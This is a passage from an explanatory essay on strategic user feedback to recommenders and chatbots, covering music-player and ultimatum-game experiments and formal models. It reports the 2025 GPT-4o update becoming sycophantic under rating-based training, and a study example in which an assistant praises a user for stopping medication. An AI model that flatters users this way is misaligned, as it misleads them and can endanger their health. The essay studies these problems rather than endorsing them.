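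They then looked at cases where only the revision based on the complaint had resolved the issue, and asked another language model to pick the better revision. It picked the successful revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If that is typical, a company that uses such a judge could wrongly conclude that its users' complaints are worthless.

The results for real chats are less certain than they look, because a language model also decided whether each issue had been resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators. The kappa was 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The evidence is better for replies in which the researchers had planted an error and so knew what needed fixing. For those replies, the kappa was 0.81, and simulated feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small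 model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model remove complaints that should not apply to everyone who asks the same question, which left only 47.9% of them. They give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Most such users presumably want this recipe to be vegan, and perhaps the next one, but don't want to change the recipes other people get. The correction would be useful in the conversation's context or in the assistant's memory of that user. A company that trains on the correction without this filter treats one user's diet as a fault in the original recipe.

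### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case in which ratings may have made an assistant worse. OpenAI first attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). In a longer account, it later said it believed that the update's changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had together weakened its primary reward signal (Willison, 2025). The same account said the primary signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

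OpenAI also looks at ratings when it tests a new model on a small number of users before release. So if users rate flattering replies too highly, the error can affect both the model's training and the decision to release it.

Mistaken beliefs could cause such an error. Suppose 1,000 people get a flattering reply, and 600 of them dislike it. Most of the 600 think ratings do nothing, so only 12 of them (2%) tap thumbs-down. Of the 400 who like the reply, 24 (6%) tap thumbs-up out of appreciation. Two-thirds of the ratings are then positive, although most people disliked the reply.

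However, these numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not show that mistaken beliefs caused the sycophancy. It doesn't discuss what users thought their ratings did. It also doesn't establish that the ratings were the main cause, since they were one of several changes that "may have played a part".

A simpler explanation is that people often like flattery. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, an assistant praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming but felt deceived when she saw the more cautious reply beside it. If she had seen only the first reply in a real chat, she might have given it a sincere thumbs-up, whatever she believed about ratings. In 57 of 310 cases, participants preferred manipulation even after noticing it.

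After the episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help with people who enjoy flattery at first and regret it later, but it would not by itself help with people who stay silent because they think the thumbs-down does nothing. Finding out how much each group contributes would require changing what people believe about their feedback and seeing whether the feedback changes. Experiments that tell people they are training an AI try to do this.

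## Testing whether beliefs change feedback

To test whether people's beliefs about a feed affect their feedback, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the feedback changes too. Interviews can show what people believe, and audits can show whether they are right, but neither shows whether the beliefs affect what people click. A person may think that likes bring more of the same and still press "like" only when they enjoy a song.

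Naive users will press "like" as often as before, even if they learn that a music player uses likes or that they will get personal recommendations at the end. Strategic users should respond to both pieces of information. In the cat-video formula, a new description of the algorithm changes b (the believed effect of an action), and the prospect of recommendations raises n (the number of later items). Neither changes e (enjoyment of the current item).

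Researchers can't observe e directly, but they can randomly assign people to hear different descriptions. The groups will then have much the same taste in music on average, so a large difference in their feedback must come from the descriptions they heard.

### The music-player experiment

Earlier evidence that people steer their feeds, such as a survey of TikTok users by Haupt and colleagues, relied mostly on what people said they did. Cen and colleagues instead recorded behaviour on their own music player. They recruited 750 people from an online panel and excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual. That left 657. (Their regression tables list 660, and they don't explain the difference.)

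Participants could like, dislike, skip, restart or jump around within each song. The player picked songs at random from the top songs in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. If their feedback had affected the selection, people who pressed "like" more would have heard different songs, and the researchers couldn't have told whether the information or the music had changed their behaviour.

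The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers gave each participant one of two accounts of the study. Half read that its purpose was to learn what music the general population likes. The other half read that an algorithm would learn their own preferences and recommend songs to them at the end.
2. Everyone listened for five minutes, after instructions to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. This gave the researchers a baseline.
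3. The researchers then gave each participant one of three descriptions. One repeated the earlier instructions. Another said that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and the third said that it would pay more attention to how long people spent on each song.
4. Everyone listened for another five minutes, and the researchers compared the groups' behaviour in this session.

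Combining each of the two accounts with each of the three descriptions gave six groups of about 110 people. The table shows how each message changed average behaviour in the second session. Likes and dislikes are the number of songs a participant rated either way. A fast skip is one within the first five seconds of a song. Dashboard clicks include pausing and jumping to another part of the song.

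| Message | Likes and dislikes | Fast skips | Dashboard clicks | Variation in listening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change | Perhaps lower |
| Listening time counts more | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change | Perhaps higher |
| Personal recommendations will follow | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 | Lower |

The descriptions, only a sentence or two long, had a large effect on how many songs people rated, even though the player chose songs in the same way for everybody. People who thought likes and dislikes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time counted.

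The fall of 3.0 is more informative than the rise of 2.9. The description of listening time did not mention likes, yet people who read it pressed the buttons less than people who received no new information. They must have already believed that likes count, and believed it less after reading that something else counted more. The share of participants who rated at most one song was 15% in the group with no new information, 4% among those who read about likes, and 23% among those who read about listening time, so the descriptions changed whether some people used the buttons at all.

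The evidence on listening time is weaker. Cen and colleagues expected strategic listeners who thought listening time counted to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which might increase the variation between songs without changing the average. Variation rose in the group that read about listening time and fell in the group that read about likes, but neither change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.06 for both). This gap matters because many platforms learn more from watching and listening than from buttons. Such an effect may be harder to find in five minutes, when staying longer on one song leaves less time for the rest.

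The promise of recommendations led people to rate more songs, skip more of them within seconds, and spend roughly a fifth less time on each. Cen and colleagues think these participants went through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from, even though this meant enjoying the music less. If so, their behaviour was strategic in the strict sense, because they gave up enjoyment now to get better songs later.

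However, people who skip more also hear more songs, so they have more chances to rate one. An appendix to the paper reports ratings as a proportion of the songs each person heard. Measured this way, both descriptions still had clear effects, but the promise of recommendations did not have a statistically significant effect on ratings. Its effect on the proportion of fast skips was borderline. The promise may therefore have led people to look through more music without making them more likely to rate a given song. Cen and colleagues say these results do not change their interpretation, and looking through songs quickly does fit their account. It would also fit a person who reads that the study is about discovering music and becomes curious about what else is in the pool.

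### People responded even without a promise of recommendations

If listeners rate songs to improve what they hear later, the description of the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. A strategic listener who expects none has little reason to care whether the algorithm counts likes or listening time. Researchers can test for this interaction by checking whether the effect of the description depends on whether they promised recommendations.

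Cen and colleagues found no clear interaction for any outcome, which they call surprising. The next table gives approximate averages for likes and dislikes, calculated from their published regression coefficients.

| | No new information | Likes and dislikes count more | Listening time counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise of recommendations | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Promise of recommendations | 11 | 14 | 7 |

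In both rows, the description of likes raised the number of ratings by roughly a quarter, and the description of listening time cut it by roughly a third. The absolute changes are slightly larger in the second row, but only because those participants rated more songs to begin with. If the descriptions had affected only people who expected recommendations, all three numbers in the first row would have been 7. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the rows, but it probably would have detected a difference that large.

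One explanation from Cen and colleagues is that participants already believed recommenders give the most weight to likes, so when they had a reason to influence the algorithm, they pressed the buttons more, whatever the description said. This could explain why the promise of recommendations raised ratings in every column, but not why people who weren't promised recommendations responded to the descriptions.

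Habit is a better explanation for that. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who steer Spotify every day may keep steering in an experiment, even with nothing to gain. They argue that this strengthens their case, because habitual steering in the group with no promise would make the two groups more alike and so hide part of the promise's effect. This argument is sound for the promise, but habit could explain the first row only if people were in the habit of finding out what a system counts and then doing more of it. People who pressed "like" out of routine would have kept doing so after reading about listening time, and these participants pressed it less.

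Participants may also have expected their ratings to influence the next song. Nobody promised them this, but the instructions asked them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora, where ratings might well have that effect. If participants expected this, people in both rows had later songs to think about, and those in the second row simply had more. The strategic model would then predict a weaker response in the first row, but still some response.

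A simpler possibility is that people were trying to communicate well. The researchers had said that they wanted to learn what music people like, and then that they would learn it mainly from likes and dislikes. A cooperative person who reads this will use the buttons to report their opinions, without needing to think about later songs. They are not naive either, since their feedback depends on what the researchers said as well as on the song.

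Communicating and steering would both mislead a platform that compared the number of likes from people with different beliefs. Someone who thinks only listening time counts will leave many songs they love unrated, and the platform may take them for an indifferent listener. But the two motives lead to different mistakes about individual songs, because a person who is communicating gives a thumbs-up to songs they like, while a person who is steering may give one to a song they hate, as the Blink-182 listener did.

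The main results can't separate these motives, because the outcome adds likes and dislikes together and the researchers didn't independently measure what people thought of each song. The survey at the end provides a little evidence. A second participant also mentioned a Blink-182 song from the sessions, saying they were "not really crazy about" the band but had hoped to push the algorithm towards rock. So at least two people in the experiment tried to steer the algorithm, and one of them certainly misreported their opinion of a song to do it, though we don't know how many others did the same.

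A subgroup comparison also gives some indirect support for steering. The promise of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs and infrequent users to rate 1.5 more. The strategic model predicts this difference because people who listen to a lot of music have more to gain from good recommendations. However, this was one of several subgroup comparisons, and the researchers had not planned it. They had intended to compare TikTok users with non-users, but left the question about TikTok out of the survey by mistake.

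### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

Participants in an experiment often guess what the researchers hope to see, and some act accordingly. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect. It is a concern here because telling participants that an algorithm uses their likes sounds a lot like asking them to like more posts.

Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain their main results. They point out that each participant saw only one account of the study, so those who expected recommendations couldn't easily work out what the researchers were comparing them with. The account they read also didn't say which actions the algorithm tracked, yet it increased even dashboard clicks, which the researchers had never mentioned. This rules out participants following hints about specific buttons, but participants could still have clicked on everything because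 they thought people testing a music-discovery algorithm wanted to see a lot of activity. They could have formed that impression without knowing about the other group.

Their second argument is that the descriptions changed behaviour they did not mention. The strongest evidence against a crude demand effect is the fall in ratings among people who read about listening time. Nobody had asked these participants to press "like" less often, so they had to infer that likes mattered less, which requires some idea of how the algorithm learns. But a person who only wanted to be helpful could make the same inference, because rating songs is less useful to researchers who are going to look at listening time. The researchers also cite a significant change in the variation of listening time among people who read about likes, but according to their own results section, that change was not significant after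 correction.

Cen and colleagues also observe that participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips when promised recommendations, while older ones made only 1.3 more. They think a demand effect is unlikely to differ by age. This is their weakest argument, since younger people could try to please researchers in different ways from older people. Both groups also gave more ratings, with an increase of 4.4 for the older group and 2.7 for the younger, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cen and colleagues nevertheless say that older participants did the opposite of younger ones and gave more likes.

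These arguments make it unlikely that participants merely did as they thought they were told. They don't show whether people were steering towards better songs or helping the researchers understand their taste, but both explanations require participants to form a belief about what the algorithm counts and act on it. That belief had no basis in how the player chose songs during the sessions, so the experiment is good evidence that people adjust explicit feedback to suit false beliefs.

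How far this applies to ordinary apps is less certain. The researchers told participants how the algorithm learned just before measuring their behavior. Users of real apps have to work that out, and may not be thinking about it when they tap "like". Cen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect steering to be more common on TikTok than in music, because TikTok users are more aware of the algorithm, but the experiment can't test that.

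### What participants said about their own steering

After the listening sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they had changed how they interacted with the songs, and 53% said they probably or definitely had. People who had received a new description were more likely to say so, by 23 percentage points if it was about likes and by 16 points if it was about listening time.

Their answers did not reliably reflect their behaviour. Among people who did not report a change, the description of likes still raised ratings by 2.1 and the description of listening time lowered them by 3.4. These effects did not differ significantly from those among people who reported a change. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may steer without being aware of it. Some may also have misread the question or forgotten what they did. Interview studies such as the one by Li and colleagues rely on people's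 own accounts, so they could miss a good deal of feedback that depends on beliefs.

When the researchers asked about "talking" to algorithms in daily life, about 47% of participants reported clear cases of steering, 28% did not, and 25% gave answers that were hard to classify. These figures are imprecise. ChatGPT classified the same answers in ten separate sessions, and the share showing steering averaged 47% with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. It would not have been unusual for one session to find steering in 30% of answers and another in 65%. The researchers read the answers themselves to identify common motives, but did not report their own count.

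The question also gave the examples of pressing thumbs-up to get similar songs and avoiding an advertisement for fear of seeing more like it. People who had never thought of these acts as talking to an algorithm may have recognised their own behaviour and said yes. Respondents had also just finished an experiment in which many had read about how an algorithm learns.

The individual answers are more useful than the percentage because they show how misleading deliberate feedback can be. One person said they clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked, clicked "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and left the room while others played, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them. They then watched what they wanted through their subscriptions. Another would leave a playlist of one genre running for a day or two to get more of it. Several used private browsing or separate accounts to keep a video from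 affecting their recommendations, so their main account's history is missing things that interested them.

### Training an AI to bargain

Participants using the music player could gain, at most, better songs for themselves. A second group of experiments tested whether people change their behaviour to teach a system something that may benefit only others.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers that seem unfair.

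Participants played as the second player and received offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their choices would be used to train an AI to make offers, and told the others nothing about training. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6.

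People who knew they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. The natural way to teach fairness in this game is to turn down unfair offers, which costs the participant money. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same team (Treiman, Ho and Kool), reports that people gave up reward to teach an AI fairness.

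Suppose a person would ordinarily accept $2 out of $10, but rejects it when they think an AI is learning from them. A model that treated the rejection as their ordinary preference would overestimate how much they will pay to avoid an unfair deal. If it made decisions on their behalf, it could turn down offers they would gladly have taken. The person may also have got what they wanted, which was an AI that treats people fairly. As with the thumbs-up for Blink-182, they were using their choice to tell the system how to behave in future.

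These results help explain the behaviour of music listeners who expected no recommendations. The researchers had told them that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. The listeners may have wanted their own taste to count, just as the players in the ultimatum game wanted to make an AI fairer for others. Defining strategic users as only those who seek better recommendations for themselves leaves out this motive.

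Treiman and colleagues also invited participants to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to play as if they were still training it. This supports the idea that steering can become a habit, and that some listeners in the music experiment brought the habit with them. Telling people that their feedback no longer counts may therefore not reveal their genuine preferences, at least for a while.

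The experiments share a weakness with the music player. A participant who reads that an AI will learn from them may become more conscious of how their choices look, and reject an unfair offer because that seems right in front of an audience. Kool cautioned in the WashU article that the team had not asked participants about their motives, and that participants may not have been thinking ahead. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes the two main possibilities as an intuitive response driven by social norms and a deliberate attempt to gain something. Only the deliberate attempt requires a full dynamics belief, which includes an expectation about what the AI will do differently after a rejection.

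The ultimatum game also differs greatly from rating a chatbot's replies. The experiments suggest that ratings could change if a company told users more clearly how it used their ratings in training, and that people might then rate replies according to what they want everyone to receive. This remains a guess because nobody in these experiments rated replies.

### Surveys and field experiments since 2024

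As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the music-player experiment or a field test that changed what users of a real platform believed about its algorithm. Such a study could easily have escaped notice, but the behavioural evidence appears to come from a few experiments by two teams.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a large project that mainly tested whether language models can stand in for real people in research. The project included a recent survey in which 591 people answered questions about TikTok and Netflix. Of those who answered about each platform, more than 90% thought it recommended content based on what they had interacted with before. About 53% on TikTok and 54% on Netflix said they used thumbs-up or thumbs-down because they wanted more or less of something. When asked about content they did not want to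 see again, 51% on TikTok and 31% on Netflix said they scrolled past it faster or changed how they interacted with other content.

Peng and colleagues count all of these people as strategic. But most recommenders invite users to press thumbs-up for more of the same, and someone who loves a film and wants similar ones can press it without misrepresenting anything. Although the figures show that many people think about the effect of their feedback, they don't show how often this leads people to give ratings that differ from how they feel, which is what would mislead a recommender.

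The project's results also give a reason not to test these ideas on simulated users, which can greatly overstate how many people use feedback to steer their recommendations. Peng and colleagues gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked it to answer the new survey as that person would. In 99.5% of cases, the simulated Netflix users said they used the thumbs buttons to influence recommendations, compared with 54% of the people they were imitating.

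Some people also try to steer what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people, most of whom believed that their interactions affected other people's recommendations as well as their own. Thirty-two said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. One ignored a post, hoping the platform would show it to fewer people. This motive is closer to those in the ultimatum game than to that of someone looking for more punk. As with the other surveys, these are self-reports that nobody checked against behaviour.

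The closest thing to a field test is an experiment that changed the feed itself. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

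Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign made it show them more, they responded, and it adjusted their feeds. The study did not tell users anything new about how the algorithm worked, so it can't show whether beliefs affect feedback on a real platform.

Testing whether beliefs change feedback would be hard on a real platform. If a platform told some users that likes count for more, they might press "like" more often on the first day. By the next week, the extra likes would have changed their feeds, and they would be responding to different videos as well as to a different belief. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by making a player that did not respond to listeners' feedback. Few real platforms would be willing to ignore feedback for long.

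## What a system learns when it takes feedback at face value

When users act strategically, a platform that takes their feedback at face value can miss tastes they hide, overestimate tastes they exaggerate, or misjudge how they would respond to a different algorithm. It can also mistake behaviour that the company prompted for a sign of what people want. Most of the evidence for these errors comes from mathematical models, which can show how an error arises but not how common it is.

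### Hidden tastes

Cen and colleagues (2023) describe a platform that sorts films into horror and comedy. It has three models of its users: people who watch only horror, only comedy, or both. It earns something from every click, and mostly recommends whatever its current model of the user suggests they will click.

In an invented example, a viewer would enjoy eight of a platform's ten horror films and two of its ten comedies. If she clicks on everything she would enjoy, her clicks on the two comedies rule out the model in which she watches only horror. The platform then classes her as a viewer of both genres and recommends them equally, so she likes half of what she sees. If she ignores the comedies, the platform classes her as a horror-only viewer and recommends only horror, so she likes about 80% of what she sees.

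The platform gains too, because she clicks more often. Cen and colleagues prove that steering never lowers the platform's payoff in their example as long as the algorithm stays the same, and that this holds more generally if the platform's and users' goals are similar enough. They describe steering as a form of coordination. The platform has no category for a horror fan with two favourite comedies, so the viewer chooses the category that suits her best. As a result, the platform has no record that she likes those comedies.

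The benefit depends on the viewer being right about how the platform works. Suppose the platform actually sorts films into old and new, and the viewer's favourite horror films include some of each. If she ignores comedies, the platform still classes her as someone who watches everything and recommends films from the whole catalogue. She clicks on eight of the 20 films instead of the ten she would have clicked on without steering. She and the platform are both worse off, and her record still doesn't show that she likes the two comedies.

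### Misread comparisons between algorithms

Hidden tastes cause more trouble when the platform considers a new algorithm. A viewer might like six of the ten horror films and five of the ten comedies, but click only on horror to get a horror feed. Suppose the platform is considering removing films it has labelled toxic, which happen to be the six horror films he likes and the five comedies he dislikes. If it removed them, he would start clicking on comedies, get a comedy feed and enjoy all of it. But the platform would predict from his past clicks that he would click on nothing that remains.

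In Cen and colleagues' version, the platform shows toxic films less often instead of removing them. They prove that, for some combinations of tastes and toxicity labels, the platform will predict that the change would reduce its payoff when it would in fact increase it. Under some technical conditions, the prediction can be almost as wrong as possible even if the platform can model nearly any behaviour and the new algorithm is very similar to the old one. This is because a small change to the algorithm can make a different strategy best for the user, whose behaviour then changes abruptly.

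Giving the platform more detailed models of its users can also backfire. Suppose it adds a fourth model that closely matches the clicks of someone steering towards horror, but leads to recommendations that person doesn't want. The clicks that used to bring up horror no longer work, so the user has to find another way to get it, and the platform may get fewer clicks.

These proofs show that such users could exist, but they don't show that real users often behave this way. A platform could also test the new algorithm on a sample of people. The test would reveal the clicks on comedies, but the platform would still have to work out why people were clicking.

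### Exaggerated tastes

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, study how people behave when a platform is still getting to know them. They use a signalling game, in which one side has private information and chooses its actions partly for what they will convey to the other. It has three steps:

1. The platform commits to a policy, which is a rule for turning a record of what someone has watched into a later recommendation. Users know the rule.
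2. In a "cold start" phase, the platform shows each user a mix of content, and users decide how much of each kind to watch.
3. The platform applies its rule to the record and recommends one kind of content from then on.

The platform in this game has exactly the same goal as its users. Its only mistake is to assume that, during the cold start, people watched whatever they enjoyed.

The paper's main example has three kinds of video, which I will label football (majority taste), folk music (minority taste) and mainstream (shared taste).

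In one numerical example, majority users enjoy all football videos and 90% of mainstream ones. Minority users enjoy 90% of folk videos, 90% of mainstream ones and no football videos. Watching a video is worth 1 to someone who enjoys it and −1 to someone who doesn't. The later feed counts twice as much as the cold start.

The platform's rule gives folk videos to anyone who has watched at least one, and also to anyone who has watched nothing at all. Everyone else gets football. An empty record suggests a folk fan because folk fans skip more of what they see, although this inference works only if they make up at least about 43% of users. (The paper's formula gives 57%, apparently because of a sign error.)

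The cold start is short, so a folk fan may happen not to watch any folk videos. If she has watched a mainstream video, the platform then classifies her as a majority user and shows her football. This happens about 19% of the time if she watches whatever she enjoys. A folk feed is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to her, so her expected loss is about 0.19 × 1.8 = 0.35. She can avoid that loss by skipping every mainstream video, which loses her only 0.30 in enjoyment during the cold start. She therefore skips videos she would like, and the platform infers that folk fans dislike mainstream content.

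Minority users may also watch folk videos they don't enjoy, to make sure at least one is on their record. Haupt and colleagues report both this and the avoidance of other videos in the same example, but the example's rule gives users a reason only to avoid videos. Someone who skips football and mainstream videos will get folk anyway, so they gain nothing by watching folk videos they dislike.

It can pay under a different rule. If folk fans were only 5% of users, the platform would assume that an empty record belonged to a football fan. Watching every folk video, instead of just the enjoyable 90%, would raise a folk fan's chance of having one on her record from 25.9% to 28.3%. That is worth about 0.044 to her and costs 0.033. (She would then have no reason to avoid mainstream videos.)

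Haupt and colleagues also prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, if a platform takes viewing at face value and users care enough about their later feeds, at least some users will not simply watch what they enjoy. When there are two types of user, people in a group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the others in their group stopped doing so. For example, if most folk fans avoid mainstream videos, the platform learns that anyone who watches them is probably not a folk fan, so the remaining folk fans have more reason to avoid them too.

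The users in this game know the platform's rule, and Haupt and colleagues leave folk theories to later work. But a folk music fan who wrongly believes that mainstream videos will ruin her feed has the same reason to skip them. The platform would then draw the same false conclusion about her taste, and she would give up videos she enjoys without getting better recommendations.

### What TikTok users said they do

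To see whether people behave like this, Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their feeds. In their free-text answers, 21% described watching more of what they wanted to see, and 17% described giving explicit feedback such as likes and follows.

Some answers match the exaggeration in the model. One person wrote that they were "careful to watch completely videos that fall under the correct category", even if a particular video didn't interest them. Others hid their tastes. Nearly 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode. Nine people mentioned videos that would otherwise clog their feeds, and another nine wanted to explore new subjects. Ten more said they would watch things they didn't want to be associated with, which may have more to do with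 embarrassment than with steering the feed.

The researchers also asked people which videos they would watch to get more sport in their feeds. Most chose videos about beard-cutting and weight loss over videos of a song at a historic venue and dog training. To see less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half based their choices on which content they associated with men or women.

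These are dynamics beliefs, and acting on them could help make them true. If many sports fans watched beard-cutting videos to get more sport in their feeds, a recommender that took this at face value would learn that the two interests go together. It might then recommend sport to people who watch beard-cutting videos, as the sports fans had expected.

The survey doesn't show how often any of this happens on TikTok. It relied on what people said they did, and its respondents were older than typical TikTok users, with about half between 40 and 69. Earlier questions asked them to explain why TikTok showed them certain videos, which may have made them more likely to describe their behaviour as steering. The 60% also includes people who press "like" only on videos they enjoy, as in the survey by Peng and colleagues.

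### Giving users less reason to steer

In one of the three remedies Haupt and colleagues propose, a platform could treat minority groups as larger than its data suggest. This would make it easier for members of those groups to be recognised without exaggerating, but the platform would misclassify more of the other users.

Another option is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform tells users that certain videos will not affect their recommendations. If this covered mainstream videos, folk fans could enjoy them without changing what they're shown later, but the platform would have less information for telling users apart. The platform could also change what it shows during the cold start, choosing videos that people enjoy and that reveal differences in taste. Few videos may do both, since the ones that everyone likes reveal little about those differences.

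Incognito mode works only if users believe that their activity isn't training the feed. People who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept playing as if they were still training it, even after the researchers told them they weren't. Some TikTok users might therefore keep avoiding mainstream videos in incognito mode.

The evidence suggests that people use explicit feedback strategically. In the music-player experiment, likes and dislikes changed more clearly with people's beliefs than listening time did, and one TikTok user in Haupt and colleagues' survey admitted pressing like on things they didn't enjoy to get more of that type. Haupt and colleagues nonetheless suggest that platforms can use explicit feedback without worrying about strategy, because pressing a button doesn't require anyone to give up a video they enjoy.

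Switching to a signal that users aren't thinking about may help for a while. Cen and colleagues give the example of Facebook losing trust in people's likes and measuring how long they pause on a post instead. Once users find out, they may start to control how they scroll and may trust the company less. Cen and colleagues would rather have platforms remove users' reasons for steering their feeds, for instance by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

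### Boosting content for other people

People sometimes exaggerate their interest in something so that others will see it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* describes campaigns on TikTok in which readers interact more with books by marginalised authors, whose work they believe the platform suppresses. The paper models when such campaigns could succeed.

The recommender in the model looks for patterns in a table of everyone's ratings, but keeps only the strongest because it can't collect enough data to learn them all. It measures a pattern's strength by its singular value, which grows with the number and size of the ratings that fit the pattern.

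Suppose 100 readers each give a popular book a rating of 1, and nine other readers each give a niche book a rating of 1. The strengths of the two patterns are √100 = 10 and √9 = 3. If the platform discards patterns weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the niche book and recommends the popular one to everyone.

Now suppose 50 of the popular book's readers also give the niche book 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 4.6, so the platform keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the nine readers who want it. The 50 readers still get the popular book because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, they would have got the niche book instead.

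The platform's estimate of 50 people's tastes is now wrong, yet its recommendations are better. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* gives conditions under which such a campaign helps some users without harming any. The platform can also gain, whether its goal is accurate recommendations or just more engagement, which the helpers' extra ratings provide.

The researchers also tested the idea on records from the book-review site Goodreads. They added books by niche authors to the histories of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, then trained a recommender on the result. Its recommendations improved for readers who liked those niche authors, while its overall accuracy barely changed. In this simulation, the helpers acted together. Real helpers would have to coordinate and judge how much to exaggerate, probably without knowing whether the platform was suppressing the books.

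### Steering against one's own impulses

A platform that takes watch time at face value will recommend more of what people watch, including things they wish they had skipped. This makes it harder for those people to steer their recommendations. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what it takes for such a user to change the platform's behaviour. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to start watching or listening, an impulsive part determines how long they continue, and the platform tries to maximise the time they spend.

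In one of the paper's examples, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose that once they start, they listen to the singer for 30 minutes on average and to calm music for ten. If they always accept both, the platform will recommend the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the platform, they have to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time, because accepting a third of the time still gives the platform an average of 30 × 1/3 = 10 minutes, the same as calm music.

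Each time users refuse content, they give up some enjoyment now in return for a better feed later. Shirali defines the "burden of alignment" as how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. Users who don't look that far ahead do better by giving in, which benefits the platform. The same conflict can arise when an engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot that earns money from longer conversations.

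Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort and brings no immediate benefit, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce the burden on the user, who can object to the singer without having to refuse the songs so often. But this assumes that the platform interprets the signal correctly and that users know it does. A person who thinks the click does nothing has to rely on the harder method of refusing what tempts them.

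### A campaign that changed later recommendations

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform boosted reminders from 28 celebrities in the late-night feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, and a typical user received about 400 videos a day.

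Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. Only 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second, so the 14.75% rise in late-night use is averaged over many people who never got one. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among those who received a reminder because of the boost. Late-night use across the whole group was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, while the effect on overall use faded after about six weeks.

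The feeds also changed over those eight weeks. The share of recommendations about games was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, rising from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The share about celebrities was 0.6% higher, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had neglected a real taste. If so, taking the feedback at face value may have been right here. Their view is supported by the fact that users went on to watch a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category. They did not watch more live streams, which the campaign did not affect, so they had probably not just become fonder of the platform.

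However, games gained much more than celebrity content, which is odd if the recommender had learned that users liked celebrities. Luo and colleagues also report that celebrity recommendations increased most for users who had previously received a moderate amount of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They used changes in people's feeds to infer what the recommender had learned, and did not examine the model itself.

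Watching more at 3 a.m. also doesn't show that people were better off. Some may have been giving in to the kind of impulse Shirali describes, and Luo and colleagues leave the effect on users' welfare open.

A campaign that changed users' beliefs could distort a recommender's estimates of their preferences more directly. If a streaming service announced that likes and dislikes now counted for more, its listeners might well rate more songs, as people did in the music-player experiment. If the service took the extra ratings at face value, it would mistake this change in belief for stronger opinions about music.

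### When feedback is meant as teaching

A platform that expects people to steer can avoid some of these errors. Haupt and colleagues prove that users do at least as well under a platform that anticipates their strategies as under one that takes their behaviour at face value. This is because the first platform could always adopt the second one's policy, so it will choose a different one only if that is at least as good. But the first platform has to know how common different tastes are, which is hard to learn from data people produced while steering.

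Deliberate feedback can be more informative than naive feedback. Haupt and colleagues relate their game to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person acts partly to teach a machine what they want.

Suppose a music service offers a punk song, a pop song and a pop-punk song. There are three equally common kinds of listener. One enjoys anything with punk in it, another enjoys anything with pop in it, and the third enjoys only pop-punk. Each listener chooses one song.

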